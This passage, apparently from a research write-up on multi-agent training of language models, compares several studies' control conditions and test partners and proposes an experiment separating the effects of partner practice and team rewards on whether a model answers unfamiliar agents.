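| Zhao and colleagues | A single agent trained alone | The training team, in the main results |
| Zeng and colleagues | A solo-trained model in every role, with unequal computation | Fixed roles, on similar problems |
| Piche and colleagues | The same training with individual rewards | New opponents, in the same games |
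| Wu and colleagues | The same model with a reward for the next reply | Real people and a new kind of question, compared with untrained models |
| Sun, Zhou and colleagues | The same model with a reward for the task only | Simulated users with some new preferences |

Zeng and colleagues have the best solo control, but their agents couldn't choose whether to cooperate. Sun, Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing models with unfamiliar partners, but their task-only agent wasn't trained solo, because it could question a user throughout training. The programmers in their study also didn't try the task-only agent.

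A better experiment would train three copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. One copy would work alone, and the other two would work with changing partners, one for an individual score and one for a team score. Each copy would then join unfamiliar agents, one of which would ask it for a fact it could send in a single message. If practice with partners matters more, both copies that had it should answer more often than the solo copy. If the reward matters more, the copy trained for a team score should answer more often than the other two. Testing the original checkpoint as well would show whether solo training had reduced the model's willingness to answer or left it unchanged.
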